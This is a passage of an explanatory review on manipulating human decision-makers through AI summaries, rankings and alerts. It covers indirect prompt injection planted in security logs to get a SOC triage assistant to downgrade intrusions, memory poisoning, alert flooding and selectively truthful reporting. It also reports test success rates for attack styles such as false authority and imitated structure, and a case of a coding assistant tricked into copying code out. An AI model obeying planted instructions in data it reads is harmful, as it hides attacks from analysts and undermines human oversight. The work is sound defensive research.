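# Adversarial manipulation of human decision-makers through AI-generated summaries, rankings and alerts

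## How AI output comes between people and the evidence

Many organisations now place AI output between their staff and the records those staff use to make decisions. A security analyst reads a summary of the overnight logs, a recruiter sees a ranked list of applicants, and a doctor sees a flag on a scan. Anyone who can influence that output can influence the decision, often without breaking into a computer. In adversarial manipulation of human decision-makers, an attacker deliberately gets an AI system to show a person something false, one-sided or incomplete so that the person makes the decision the attacker wants.

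The operator is the person who uses the output to decide or act. The source material is whatever the system made the output from, such as logs, documents, messages or reviews. The operator could in principle check the output against the source material, but people mostly use these systems because they lack the time to do so.

### A downgraded intrusion

*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's computer systems and investigates alerts. Work in a SOC begins with triage, sorting incoming alerts by urgency and deciding which need a closer look. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), front-line analysts do the triage and a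 second tier investigates the alerts they escalate.

The assistant in the case helps with triage. It collects alerts from the monitoring platform, summarises logs, looks up threat reports on the web, recommends a severity level and drafts notes for the analyst. A human must approve destructive actions, but the assistant can rank incidents, suppress duplicates and recommend closing cases, so it has considerable influence over what the analyst looks at.

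A threat model states who the attacker is, what they can influence and what they want. Here the attacker is an outsider who wants an intrusion to pass without escalation. They have no password, no access to the model and no view of the assistant's instructions, but they can write part of the evidence. Intruders leave behind file names, web addresses, email headers and command lines, and monitoring tools record this text verbatim.

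The intruder plants a passage addressed to automated readers in one of those places. The detection tools correctly raise an alert. The assistant then gathers the related material, and the planted passage enters the same stream of text as the assistant's legitimate instructions. If the assistant treats the passage as an instruction rather than as evidence, it may lower the severity, leave the signs of compromise out of the summary or recommend closure. The case then drops down the queue. The analyst works from the top and never opens it, so the intrusion continues. The logs still contain proof of the break-in, and nobody has stolen a credential or breached the SOC's own systems.

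Security researchers call this technique indirect prompt injection. The attacker places instructions in content that a language model will later read, so that the model treats the content as a command. The attacker never needs to type anything to the model. Developers have tried to make models keep trusted instructions apart from untrusted data. Allahbakhsh and colleagues say this separation remains fragile and hard to validate across a workflow of several steps, though they do not claim it is impossible.

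Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent has a similar division of labour, according to its documentation. It handles reported phishing emails and, in preview, some cloud and identity alerts. The agent resolves alerts it classifies as false positives and leaves those it classifies as malicious open for an analyst. An analyst can inspect the agent's reasoning and change its classification, but someone must choose to review a wrongly resolved alert before the error can be corrected.

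The same agent can store an analyst's feedback on an email alert as a lesson and apply it to similar alerts later. Microsoft limits who can add lessons and runs basic checks on each one. Memory poisoning targets stored notes like these: an attacker gets an AI assistant to store a false or self-serving note that influences its later answers.

Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) reports a finding from the security firm Mandiant that a criminal group known as TeamPCP used prompt injection against AI coding assistants and against security scanners built on language models. This shows that attackers have begun to try prompt injection on such tools, but not that any analyst dismissed a real intrusion as a result. For success rates against SOC assistants, we have to rely on laboratory tests.

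### Summaries, rankings, alerts and explanations

The SOC assistant produces several kinds of output, and they affect attention in different ways.

A summary selects what readers see of a text and frames it. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, describe framing as selective emphasis and omission. They found that news summaries from 27 models often had higher rates of framing than summaries written by people. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, used a cruder measure, the tone of each source text and its summary, which a classifier labeled positive, negative or neutral. Across four models and two collections of product reviews and news interviews, the summary's label differed from the source's in 21.86% of cases. In 5.94% of cases, the summary matched the opening third of the text much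 more closely than the middle.

Those figures should be discounted somewhat, because the models were old or small even then (GPT-3.5-turbo was among them), most of the changes were to or from a neutral tone, and the study assumed, without testing, that a change of tone would sway readers. But these changes happened without anyone attacking the systems. A summariser has to leave things out, so an attacker only has to influence what it omits, and readers can't tell from the summary that a line is missing.

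People tend to look at and choose items near the top of a ranking because of their position, a tendency called position bias. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), a study based on workshops about search results, reports that people do this regardless of relevance. *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (2025) reviews eye-tracking and click studies of web search in which most attention went to the top result and few users went beyond the first screen, typically six or seven items on a desktop computer.

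The tendency to favour top-ranked results may not be a "bias". *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026) argues that rank carries information about relevance, so even a perfectly rational user would favour the top of the list. If that is right, a tampered ranking works because following honest rankings is sensible, and telling people to stop would leave them worse off whenever the ranking is honest. An alert queue differs from a page of search results because an analyst is supposed to review every alert. But products already rely on people's tendency to start at the top. For example, Microsoft describes a triage agent for its Purview data-protection service that maintains a managed queue and prioritises the riskiest activity.

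An alert interrupts operators, and without one they carry on with something else. Attackers can exploit both the interruption and its absence. Alert fatigue is the fall in attention and response that follows many alerts, most of them false or trivial. Ndichu and colleagues propose three measures for detecting it: the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious, the share on which nobody makes a decision, and the drop in analysts' accuracy over a shift. Tired analysts cope by writing blanket suppression rules, skimming by severity and relying on the tool's severity scores. In the SOC case, relying on those scores means that a file with a lowered score goes unopened. Dykstra (2026) points out in *Accountable partial understanding* that an attacker may also leave the AI system alone and act while analysts are already overwhelmed.

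A missing alert is harder for an operator to question than a false one because nothing on the screen prompts a check. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) applies this to medicine, predicting from earlier research on automation that a clinician will not independently recover a finding that an AI system omits. This prediction is an inference from those older studies rather than a measured rate.

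An explanation accompanies a verdict and gives the operator grounds for accepting it. Dykstra worries that a plausible explanation becomes a substitute for evidence, since a model may generate its reasons after the fact and its writing may be just as fluent when the basis is poor. In the SOC case, the downgraded alert could come with a paragraph arguing that the activity is benign, based on the intruder's planted claim.

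*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises experiments in which explanations increased over-reliance on AI and others in which they reduced it. The reduction came when checking the AI output was easy relative to doing the task alone. Raw logs are slow to read, which suggests that checking is often too hard in a SOC for explanations to help. Provenance, a record of where each statement in an output came from and who could have written it, would make checking easier. An analyst would presumably reconsider a "benign" verdict after seeing that its only support was a file name chosen by the suspect.

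### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust is what a person says or believes about a system, while reliance is whether they act on its output. An analyst may complain about an assistant but still close every alert it recommends closing, because two hundred more are waiting. Attackers exploit reliance, so a survey of staff trust in a tool is a poor measure of how exposed they are. Less reliance is not always safer, because people may also ignore a sound aid, often after too many false alarms. In human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, this is called disuse.

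Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system despite contrary evidence within reach. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem that the system failed to flag (an error of omission). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers have observed both kinds of error in aviation and monitoring tasks with non-AI automated systems, and that there is also evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis.

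*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a way to count errors of commission. Researchers record a person's own judgement first, then count how often the person abandons a correct judgement for wrong system output. This method does not help much with the SOC case, because an analyst who never opened the file had no first judgement to abandon.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) examines Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on the output. Awareness seems to offer limited help here, because even an analyst who knows the literature on automation bias well may be unable to weigh an indicator that the assistant left out of the summary. Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend that organisations test human review as they test any other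 security control. They think it is strongest when the reviewer gets independent evidence, sees provenance, and has the time and authority to disagree.

### Why model accuracy is a different question

Accuracy is an average over many cases, but an attacker cares about only one. An accuracy score also counts all errors equally. An analyst who sees an alert attributed to a company that does not exist will notice the mistake and read the log, but a summary that plausibly describes an intruder's activity as a routine software update lets the intruder stay. Ndichu and colleagues cite a field measurement at one large site where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. A tool could dismiss every real attack there and still be right about 99.99% of the time.

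Better accuracy may even make rare failures harder to catch. In a 2016 review, Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which cites that result, adds that current AI errors are often plausible falsehoods rather than obvious failures. A worse model is not the solution, since it would make more mistakes for people to catch, but a good score on ordinary cases cannot replace testing against an adversary.

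Manipulation also differs from ordinary model error, although the two can look identical on the analyst's screen. Ordinary errors occur because the data are noisy or the case is ambiguous. Allahbakhsh and colleagues count an error as a successful attack only if an adversary with realistic access caused it and it defeated the system's purpose. Their test is to run the assistant on a known intrusion without the planted text and confirm that it escalates, then add the text, run it again many times because outputs vary, and record how often the result changes. An assistant that already gets the clean version wrong has a quality problem. By Allahbakhsh and colleagues' definition, the shifts in tone that Alessa and colleagues measured are ordinary error, even though they might mislead a reader.

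Persuasion in open conversation is different because a person arguing with a chatbot knows that it is making a case and can answer back. The SOC analyst believes she is reading a neutral digest and never sees the party trying to influence her. In other attacks, the manipulated system causes the harm directly, without any human judgement in between. Help Net Security describes a serious failure of this kind, in a test where Mandiant's staff tricked an internal coding assistant into using its legitimate permissions to copy sensitive code to an outside account.

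### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can define a successful attack and show how harm could follow, but not how often this happens. Tests on AI systems measure the injection success rate, which is the share of attacked cases in which the AI output accepts the planted instruction, hides the problem or reaches the attacker's conclusion. Testing whether a person would believe that output requires experiments with people, which usually involve simpler tasks and lower stakes than the real job. Findings from deployed systems prove that attacks were attempted, but they exclude any that went undetected. Studies of operators at work show real workloads and habits, though seldom during a known attack, and tests of countermeasures cover only the attacks that the testers thought to include. Some kinds of evidence are also scarcer than others. Of the 87 core studies on alert screening that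 Ndichu and colleagues graded, only a small subset offered evidence from production or the field.

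## Theory: definitions and models of attacks on human judgement

The intruder in the SOC assistant case could only write text that ended up in a log. Other attackers can do more, and an attacker's access determines which defences matter. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want security testers to record an attacker's means of influence as carefully as they record passwords and network access. Otherwise a tester may report an attack that nobody could carry out in practice, or miss one that any job applicant could.

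### Points of entry

Attackers can reach an operator's judgement through the source material, through what the system retrieves or remembers, through the model, or through the interface.

| Point of entry | What the attacker must be able to do | Who usually can |
|---|---|---|
| Source material | Write something the system will read, such as a log entry, email, CV or review | Outsiders, suppliers and insiders |
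| Retrieval or memory | Get text into a document store, a web page the system searches or the notes it keeps | Outsiders if the system searches the open web; suppliers of data feeds; insiders who edit the knowledge base |
| Model | Change the training data, model files, standing instructions or connected tools | Suppliers and development staff; outsiders only after a break-in |
| Interface | Change the sort order, filters or warnings, or control how much arrives and when | Suppliers of the software and inside administrators; outsiders only through volume and timing |

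Source material is the easiest point of entry for attackers because the organisation collects their text itself. Applicants write their own CVs, sellers describe their own goods and intruders choose their own file names. But outsiders usually can't see the system's instructions or the rest of the case, so they have to guess how the model will treat their text.

A system with retrieval searches a document store or the web and gives the model the passages it finds. An outsider therefore has to publish text and get the search to select it, whereas an employee who edits the internal knowledge base can do both fairly easily. Memory poisoning is harder to trace because the later cases it affects may contain nothing the attacker wrote, so an analyst who checks the source material for those cases may find nothing wrong.

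Access to the model is rarer but more powerful, because a dishonest supplier could affect every customer at once. Allahbakhsh and colleagues consider altering a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) a realistic test if the threat model includes a breach of the organisation's model storage, but not if the attacker is an ordinary outside user.

The interface can mislead an operator even when the AI output is correct. An administrator could hide low-severity cases by default or move a warning off the first screen. Outsiders can't make those changes but can still affect how much people have to review. Dykstra gives the example of approval fatigue, where an AI agent submits many small changes for sign-off and an attacker relies on the reviewer to approve one without checking it carefully.

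### When a wrong output counts as an attack

In conventional penetration testing, testers attack an organisation's systems to find weaknesses, and they show success by stealing data, gaining privileges or disrupting a service. None of these happened in the SOC case, which counts as a successful attack only under the wider criterion of Allahbakhsh and colleagues. Under that criterion, an attack succeeds if the attacker, with only the access that the threat model allows, makes the system violate its operational objective, which is an outcome the system exists to protect or a constraint it must obey. The violation must also stem at least partly from a learned model's output, such as a summary, ranking or recommendation.

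The organisation has to write the objective down before the test. "The assistant should be trustworthy" is too vague for a test to show that it was violated. One of the paper's examples is that nobody may downgrade or close a high-severity incident without an analyst's confirmation. But an attacker who tricks the analyst into confirming the closure hasn't violated that objective, so an organisation could pass its test and still be open to attacks on human judgement. A later version in the paper fixes this by also requiring sufficient evidence.

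The definition covers direct violations, where the system itself does something unauthorised, and indirect ones, where it shapes a person's judgement so that the system's purpose fails. For an indirect violation, the output only has to "materially contribute" to the failure. This is the weakest part of the proposal, because a tired analyst might have closed the case after reading an unmanipulated summary too. To show that the attack changed the decision, testers would have to give comparable analysts the unmanipulated output and compare the two groups' decisions.

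Testers also need terms for partial results. If the planted text changes a summary but the assistant still escalates the incident, Allahbakhsh and colleagues call the result a behavioural susceptibility, which deserves monitoring but isn't yet a successful attack. If the text prevents escalation only when the assistant has a particular permission, the finding is conditional. A test in which every attack fails shows only that those attacks failed under the conditions tested.

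An attack with a low success rate in testing may still be enough for an attacker who can repeat it. Someone with a 5% chance of success per attempt has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰) if the attempts are independent. They may not be, since a system that resists a piece of text once probably tends to resist it again.

### Human review as a control with its own failure rate

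Organisations often respond to worries about AI output by requiring a person to approve it. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want that approval tested like any other control, because the system under review may also determine what the reviewer sees. They want testers to map what each system can do alone, what it can recommend or suppress, and what people are likely to accept from it.

The failure rate needs to be measured under attack, because reviewers may miss planted errors more often than ordinary ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose that planted text corrupts the summary in 40% of attacks. If reviewers catch half of the corrupted summaries, 20% of attacks get through. But reviewers who catch half of a model's ordinary mistakes might catch only 5% of the mistakes an attacker has designed to look plausible. In that case, 38% of attacks get through, only slightly fewer than with no review.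 An organisation that tested its reviewers only on ordinary mistakes would not discover this.

Dykstra uses the term "epistemic attack surface" for the exploitable gaps between what a system does and what the people responsible for it understand. Some of these gaps concern intent. An agent told to reduce alert volume may suppress a noisy signal that matters, and an attacker can exploit that interpretation of its instructions. Others concern evidence, particularly when the same agent makes a change, writes the tests for it and summarises the results. Delegated authority turns a misleading conclusion into an action, as when an operator hurriedly approves a step that the agent has presented as urgent. Attackers can also target the operator's attention. Dykstra thinks these attacks reinforce one another, so an attacker may need to exploit only the weakest point.

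On this view, a person who gets an approve button, a generated summary and very little time is a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for decisions they had no real chance to examine. Dykstra proposes two tests of whether supervision is better than this. The first, evidence linkage, is whether someone can trace each claim behind an action to inspectable evidence, stated assumptions and a responsible person. The second, invalidation latency, is the time a system takes to detect that earlier evidence no longer holds. Auditors could measure it by removing a source of log data and timing how long it takes for anyone to get a warning.

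I doubt that human review is worthless, and neither paper claims it is. But both argue from hypothetical cases, and Allahbakhsh and colleagues list measuring manipulated attention and trust as an unsolved research problem.

### Hiding one alert without spoiling the score

An attack on a ranking can defeat an objective while barely changing the usual quality score. For example, a system might rank 10,000 alerts, of which 10 are real, for an analyst who has time to open the top 500.

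Developers often score such a ranking by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the share of all possible pairs of one real and one false alert in which the real alert ranks higher. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. Here there are 10 × 9,990 = 99,900 pairs.

Suppose the ten real alerts start at ranks 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, and the analyst opens all ten. The first has 9 false alerts above it, the second 18, and the tenth 90. Across all ten, 495 pairs of one real and one false alert are in the wrong order, so the AUC is 1 − 495/99,900, or 0.9950.

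Now an attacker moves the real alert at rank 40 down to rank 900. It drops below 860 other alerts, of which 6 are real and 854 are false. AUC compares real alerts only with false ones, so it falls by 854/99,900, or 0.0085, to 0.9865. A developer might dismiss that change as noise, yet the analyst now has no chance of opening the alert.

The same loss of AUC can also be harmless. If each of the 10 real alerts slipped behind another 85 false ones, the AUC would fall by 850/99,900, again 0.0085. The lowest real alert would then be at rank 185, and the analyst would still open all 10. AUC counts every swapped pair equally, wherever it occurs in the list, but a swap changes which alerts the analyst opens only if it moves one across the stopping point at rank 500. Moving a real alert from rank 500 to 501 would lower the AUC by only about 0.00001, but the analyst would not open it.

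A better measure is the share of real alerts in the top 500, which falls from 100% to 90% in the example. But 90% may still sound acceptable, so a test against an attacker has to track the particular alert the attacker wants to hide. The example assumes that the analyst works down the list in order and stops at 500. An analyst who occasionally opened random alerts from further down would sometimes find the hidden one.

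### Flooding and the base rate

The attacker could leave the ranking system alone and add false alerts above a real one. Adding 461 false alerts at the top of the list moves the real alert at rank 40 to rank 501. The analyst then misses that alert and the six real alerts below it, and finds three of the 10.

Alert floods work well in security because most alerts are already false alarms. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) explains that intrusions are so rare among ordinary computer activity that even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alerts than real ones. Judging an alert only by the detector's accuracy, without considering how rare intrusions are, is the base-rate fallacy.

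By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alert is real equals the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts. Suppose a network has 1,000,000 events a day, of which 20 belong to intrusions, and a detector flags 90% of the intrusion events and 0.1% of the harmless ones. That gives 18 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so an alert has a 1.8% chance of being real. Flagging every intrusion event would raise that chance only to 2.0%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to about 15%, and the rate would have to fall to about 0.0018% for an alert to have an even chance of being real. Axelsson concludes that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate limits what an intrusion detector can achieve, and that the required rate may be unattainable.

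This puts defenders in a difficult position even before anyone attacks them. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies for responding to signals. An attacker can make the problem worse by adding false alerts. Adding 2,000 to the network above lowers the chance that any one alert is real from 1.8% to 0.6%. If the added alerts look like the others, an analyst who reasons perfectly should then give each alert less attention. If they are obviously repetitive, software can group them and the attack will largely fail.

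### Informational denial of service

Huang and Zhu (2021), in *RADAMS*, model flooding formally. They call the attack informational denial of service because it uses up the operator's attention, much as a denial-of-service attack overwhelms a server with traffic. In their model, an attacker who already controls parts of an industrial plant's systems mixes real attacks with feints, which are actions that take little effort and are meant to trigger alerts. In one example, repeated failed logins keep operators busy while the attacker slowly changes the temperature of a reactor.

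The attacks arrive at random intervals. Each triggers an alert, which triage software labels with details such as its source and how critical it is. The operator sees these labels but not whether the attack is real. New alerts add stress and can draw the operator away from an unfinished inspection, which then joins a queue for later. Huang and Zhu use the Yerkes–Dodson law from psychology, which states that moderate stress helps performance but further stress harms it, so in their model the operator's efficiency drops once too many alerts arrive during an inspection.

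They derive exact results for a simpler case, in which operators turn to every new alert as soon as it appears. Suppose alerts arrive at an average rate of β per second and an inspection takes d seconds. The expected number of interruptions is βd. If software mutes the next m alerts, the operator finishes as long as no more than m arrive in that time, which has probability

e^(−βd) × [1 + βd + (βd)²/2! + … + (βd)^m/m!].

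Huang and Zhu multiply this by the chance that the operator can reach a verdict given enough time, which I set to 1. With an alert every 10 seconds on average and inspections of 20 seconds, βd is 2. Without muting, an operator finishes 14% of inspections. Muting one alert raises this to 41%, and muting three raises it to 86%.

The rate and the inspection time enter the formula only as a product, a result Huang and Zhu call the Product Principle of Attention. An attacker can therefore get the same effect by sending feints twice as often or by making them take twice as long to judge. Similarly, defenders who can't reduce the number of alerts can get the same benefit by making each one quicker to check.

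The drawback of muting is that each muted alert waits longer and may be the real one. In the simplified case, this harm grows steadily with m while the gain in finished inspections levels off, so muting more alerts eventually does more harm than good. Huang and Zhu's strategy, the Resilient and Adaptive Data-driven alert and Attention Management Strategy (RADAMS), uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to choose how many upcoming alerts to make less noticeable. For each type of alert, the software estimates the long-run loss from muting none, one, two or more of the alerts that follow, and updates the estimate after every inspection. It mostly picks the option with the lowest estimated loss and occasionally tries another.

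In simulations, RADAMS reduced risk by as much as 20% compared with showing every alert normally. "Risk" here means a total of assigned costs and rewards, including $500 for identifying a real attack on the plant's physical equipment, so the figure does not mean that 20% fewer attacks succeeded. The simulations also suggested that the most destructive floods would cost the attacker more than it could bear, and that when feints were expensive, the attacker's best option was to combine them with real attacks, a "half-truth" strategy.

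Several of the assumptions behind these results remain untested. The operators were simulated, and their inspections averaged no more than about 20 seconds, which seems short for anything beyond a first look. They were also "prudent", meaning that they put an alert back in the queue when they couldn't decide, rather than guessing. The model therefore leaves out the mistake that would help an attacker most, in which a tired analyst permanently dismisses the real alert. An attacker might also exploit the muting rule by learning which alerts cause the software to mute the next few, sending one of those first, and then attacking.

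### Selective truth

Flooding makes the operator's information worse. An attacker may instead provide accurate information but carefully select which parts the operator sees. *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), by the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow, analyses this kind of choice using the example of a prosecutor who designs an investigation to persuade a judge. The same mathematics applies to a manager who chooses suppliers based on an AI system's reports.

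Suppose 30% of suppliers are sound. The manager can't tell which, and she approves a supplier whenever she is at least 50% confident that it is sound. An attacker who controls the reporting rule wants as many approvals as possible. If the system reports nothing useful, her confidence stays at 30% and she approves none. If it accurately reports which suppliers are sound, she approves those 30 in every 100.

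The attacker can double that number by choosing a check that all 30 sound suppliers and 30 of the 70 unsound ones pass. The system truthfully reports who passed. Half of those 60 suppliers are sound, so the manager is exactly 50% confident in each and approves them all. She knows the other 40 are unsound and rejects them.

No reporting rule can get more than 60% of suppliers approved. If the manager updates her beliefs correctly, her average confidence across all suppliers must equal the true rate of 30%. She approves a supplier only when her confidence is at least 50%, so approving more than 60% of them would push the average above 30% even if her confidence in the rest were zero.

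The reports leave her no better off. Without them, she would have wrongly rejected 30 sound suppliers. With them, she wrongly approves 30 unsound ones, and a 50% threshold implies that the two mistakes are equally bad. Yet each report is true. A fact-checker would confirm it, and a perfect provenance record would show that it came from a genuine check. To discover the problem, she would have to ask who chose the check and which other checks the system could have reported.

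The 60% result depends on the manager knowing the reporting rule and believing that the system follows it. This is a better description of a vendor that publishes a scoring method which happens to favour its clients than of a hidden attack. If the manager wrongly believes that every recommendation is accurate, an attacker can recommend all 100 suppliers and get 100 approvals. She may notice that no supplier ever fails, but the attacker can avoid this by matching the number of recommendations she expects. Suppose she expects 37 in 100, because she thinks the system recommends all the sound suppliers and a tenth of the others. The attacker can recommend 37 unsound suppliers instead.

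If the manager knows that someone hostile controls the reports but not what rule the reports follow, she learns nothing from a recommendation, because the attacker would like to recommend everyone. She should ignore the reports and approve nobody. Keeping the rule secret therefore helps an attacker only while the manager doesn't suspect an attack.

The model also assumes that the attacker knows her threshold, that she applies Bayes' rule correctly and that she has no other information. The result is sensitive to these assumptions. If she actually requires 60% confidence, a rule designed for a 50% threshold gets no approvals. A cautious attacker would let fewer unsound suppliers pass and accept a smaller gain. Experiments are needed to show how far real managers depart from Bayes' rule in this situation.

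### Attacks that people notice

Kamenica and Gentzkow's manager makes each decision in isolation. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, argue that people's reliance on an AI system changes with experience and that analyses of attacks have largely ignored this. They found nine papers that engaged meaningfully with human factors in a list of 9,275 on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) published between 2021 and 2025. They may have missed some because they narrowed the list with keywords and text-similarity scores before reading, but the result still shows that the field has neglected human factors.

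The central claim of one model is that visible attacks limit themselves. An obvious error warns the person that the system is unreliable, so they stop relying on it and the attacker can no longer influence their later decisions. In the model, reliance after each task is a weighted average of past reliance and the latest experience. People accept the AI output when reliance is above a threshold and otherwise decide for themselves.

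Suppose a person makes 10 decisions with a model's help, and an attack on one of them always produces a wrong answer. Fan and colleagues assume in their simulation that the model is normally wrong 20% of the time and the person 10%. If the attack comes last, the person relies on the model throughout, and the expected number of wrong decisions is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. If it comes first, the person loses trust and makes the other nine decisions alone, so the expected number is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9.

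Without an attack, the person would have followed the model every time and made 2.0 mistakes on average. The early attack therefore improves decisions slightly, because it drives the person away from a model that was worse than their own judgement. The result reverses if we swap the error rates, so that the person errs 20% of the time and the model 10%. The early attack then leads to 2.8 mistakes and the late one to 1.9. When the AI system is better than its users, loss of trust is itself harmful, and a saboteur might make an attack visible on purpose.

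In Fan and colleagues' simulations of 10 tasks, the attacker did best with two attacks, one at the beginning and one at the end, so that trust could recover in between. Further attacks did not help. This finding looks fragile to me. In the comparison of two-attack plans, reliance starts at 0.8, past reliance has a weight of 0.8 and an attacked task scores 0.3. If we leave out other influences on reliance, as the paper's derivation does, one attack brings reliance to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, exactly the threshold. The derivation also assumes that recent experience dominates, whereas the simulation gives most of the weight to the past. Fan and colleagues did vary the threshold and both error rates, and found that the best number of attacks changed only slightly with the model's accuracy. But they chose the update rule, and they acknowledge that real reliance varies more than their fixed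 equations allow.

Two further assumptions in Fan and colleagues' model fit summaries and alerts poorly. The first is that an attack on the AI system cannot deceive the person's own judgement. This makes sense for a driver who can see the stop sign that the car has misread, but an analyst who stops trusting a summary has to read the logs, which the attacker may have partly written. The second is that people assess the AI system's performance after every task. A driver notices at once that the car has failed to stop, but an analyst who dismisses a real intrusion as harmless may not learn of the mistake for months. Without that feedback, trust does not fall, and the attacker has no reason to limit the attacks.

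Fan and colleagues also assume that the attacker has complete knowledge of the system and of how its user's reliance on it changes. This is a reasonable way to study the worst case, though outsiders will rarely know this much.

### What happens when the operator realises

These models make conflicting predictions about an analyst who realises that a flood of alerts is deliberate. In Huang and Zhu's model, operators can become stressed but never suspicious, so the flood would work as well as before. In Fan and colleagues' model, operators would stop relying on the tool and use their own judgement. The model gives them as much time as they need to do this, but a flood would take that time away. A Bayesian analyst who knew that an attacker was hiding something might search harder, since a sudden burst of alerts would be evidence of an intrusion.

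An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving two groups the same flood of alerts, telling only one of them that it was deliberate, and counting the real alerts each group missed. If the warned group missed just as many, the cause would be limited attention, and training staff to recognise floods would do little good.

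## Tests on AI systems: summaries and alert triage

Researchers give a model records that contain planted text and score its output to see how often the text changes what the model reports. Many of these tests use security logs.

### Records that intruders help to write

Anyone who sends requests to a computer system writes part of its log, as the intruder did in the SOC case. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) gives the example of cloud storage, where users choose the names of the files they request, and argues that providers are right to record such text faithfully because deleting it would destroy evidence. Decoys, which are fake resources set up to attract intruders, increase defenders' exposure to such text, because an intruder can write it there and expect a defender to read it.

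*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) explains how planting text in security logs differs from indirect prompt injection through a web page or document. An attacker who plants text on a web page depends on a user's assistant retrieving it, whereas a logging system collects every request automatically. A single request can also carry both an attempted break-in and the text meant to hide it. Defenders can't assume that the logged text is trustworthy, since security logs exist to capture hostile activity.

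Planted text may not reach the model intact, because logging software cuts off some fields and reformats others. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, Seymour catalogued the attacker-written fields that survive a real company's pipeline and tested which of them could steer AI agents.

### A test of 48 combinations

Pandey and Bhujang tested how GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, labelled log entries, summarised them and recommended responses. For each of these three tasks, they generated 200 artificial entries, 120 of which recorded attacks such as password guessing or attempts to slip database commands into a web request. They planted text in one field of each attack entry and left the 80 harmless entries unchanged. They assumed the attacker had no account on the system and knew that a language model would read the logs, but not what instructions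 the model had.

The planted text came in four classes:

- **Direct command:** an order to disregard earlier instructions.
- **False authority:** an instruction that claims to come from the security team.
- **Imitated structure:** text formatted to look like the end of the log followed by an official verdict.
- **Encoded text:** a command made to look like machine-generated data.

Pandey and Bhujang tested each class of attack against an unprotected prompt and three defences. "Labelled fields" put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The "keyword filter" added a step that replaced suspicious phrases before the model saw them. "Fixed answers" used labelled fields without the filter and restricted the output to a few prewritten options. With four attacks, three tasks and four prompts, there were 48 combinations.

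Direct commands never got an attack labelled benign, and encoded text failed at every task. The other two classes did much better:

| Task | Planted text | Plain prompt | Labelled fields | Keyword filter | Fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label | Imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
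| Summary | Imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation | Imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst based on earlier research. It predicted that direct commands would get 92% of attacks labelled benign under the plain prompt, but the real figure was zero. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that developers have trained newer models to resist this well-known trick. A SOC that tests its assistant only with direct commands could wrongly conclude that the assistant is safe.

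The experiment did not test the model on the attacks without planted text, which is the comparison that Allahbakhsh and colleagues require. The results for encoded text partly make up for this. GPT-4o-mini labelled none of the attacks benign when they contained encoded text, so it could presumably recognise them without any planted text. The false claims of authority therefore probably account for most of the 68%.

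### How much the defences helped

Averaged over all attacks and tasks, the success rate fell from 26.6% with the plain prompt to 17.3% with labelled fields, 13.2% with the keyword filter and 11.8% with fixed answers. These averages understate the risk, because half of the combinations involve attacks that rarely worked even with the plain prompt, and a competent intruder would avoid those. For false authority and imitated structure alone, the average fell from 50.5% to 23.5% with fixed answers and 22.5% with the keyword filter, which makes the keyword filter slightly more effective against these attacks.

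Extra protection sometimes made the model easier to fool. With labelled fields, false claims of authority led the model to label 15% of attacks benign, but this rose to 33% when it also had to choose from fixed answers. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a restricted choice gives the false claim more influence over the result, though they didn't test this. The margin of error on each rate is about 7 to 9 percentage points, so this increase is probably too large to be chance, but many of the smaller differences in the table could be.

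The published tables don't show how often each defence caused false alarms on the 80 harmless entries. A defence that made the model suspicious of everything would lower the attack success rate but be useless in a SOC. The study also used only one model and artificial logs, which the model read one at a time. In a real investigation, an untouched entry might reveal what a tampered one hides. The 96% is the rate of distorted summaries. No analyst read them, so the study doesn't show how often they would deceive people.

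### Why omission is hard to detect

Under the plain prompt, imitated structure distorted 96% of summaries but got only 17% of attacks labelled benign. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A label counted as a failure only if it was "benign", whereas a summary counted as distorted if the model accepted the planted instruction, left out the attack or reached a benign conclusion that the log contradicted. But the scoring can't explain the whole gap, because encoded text distorted no summaries by the same standard.

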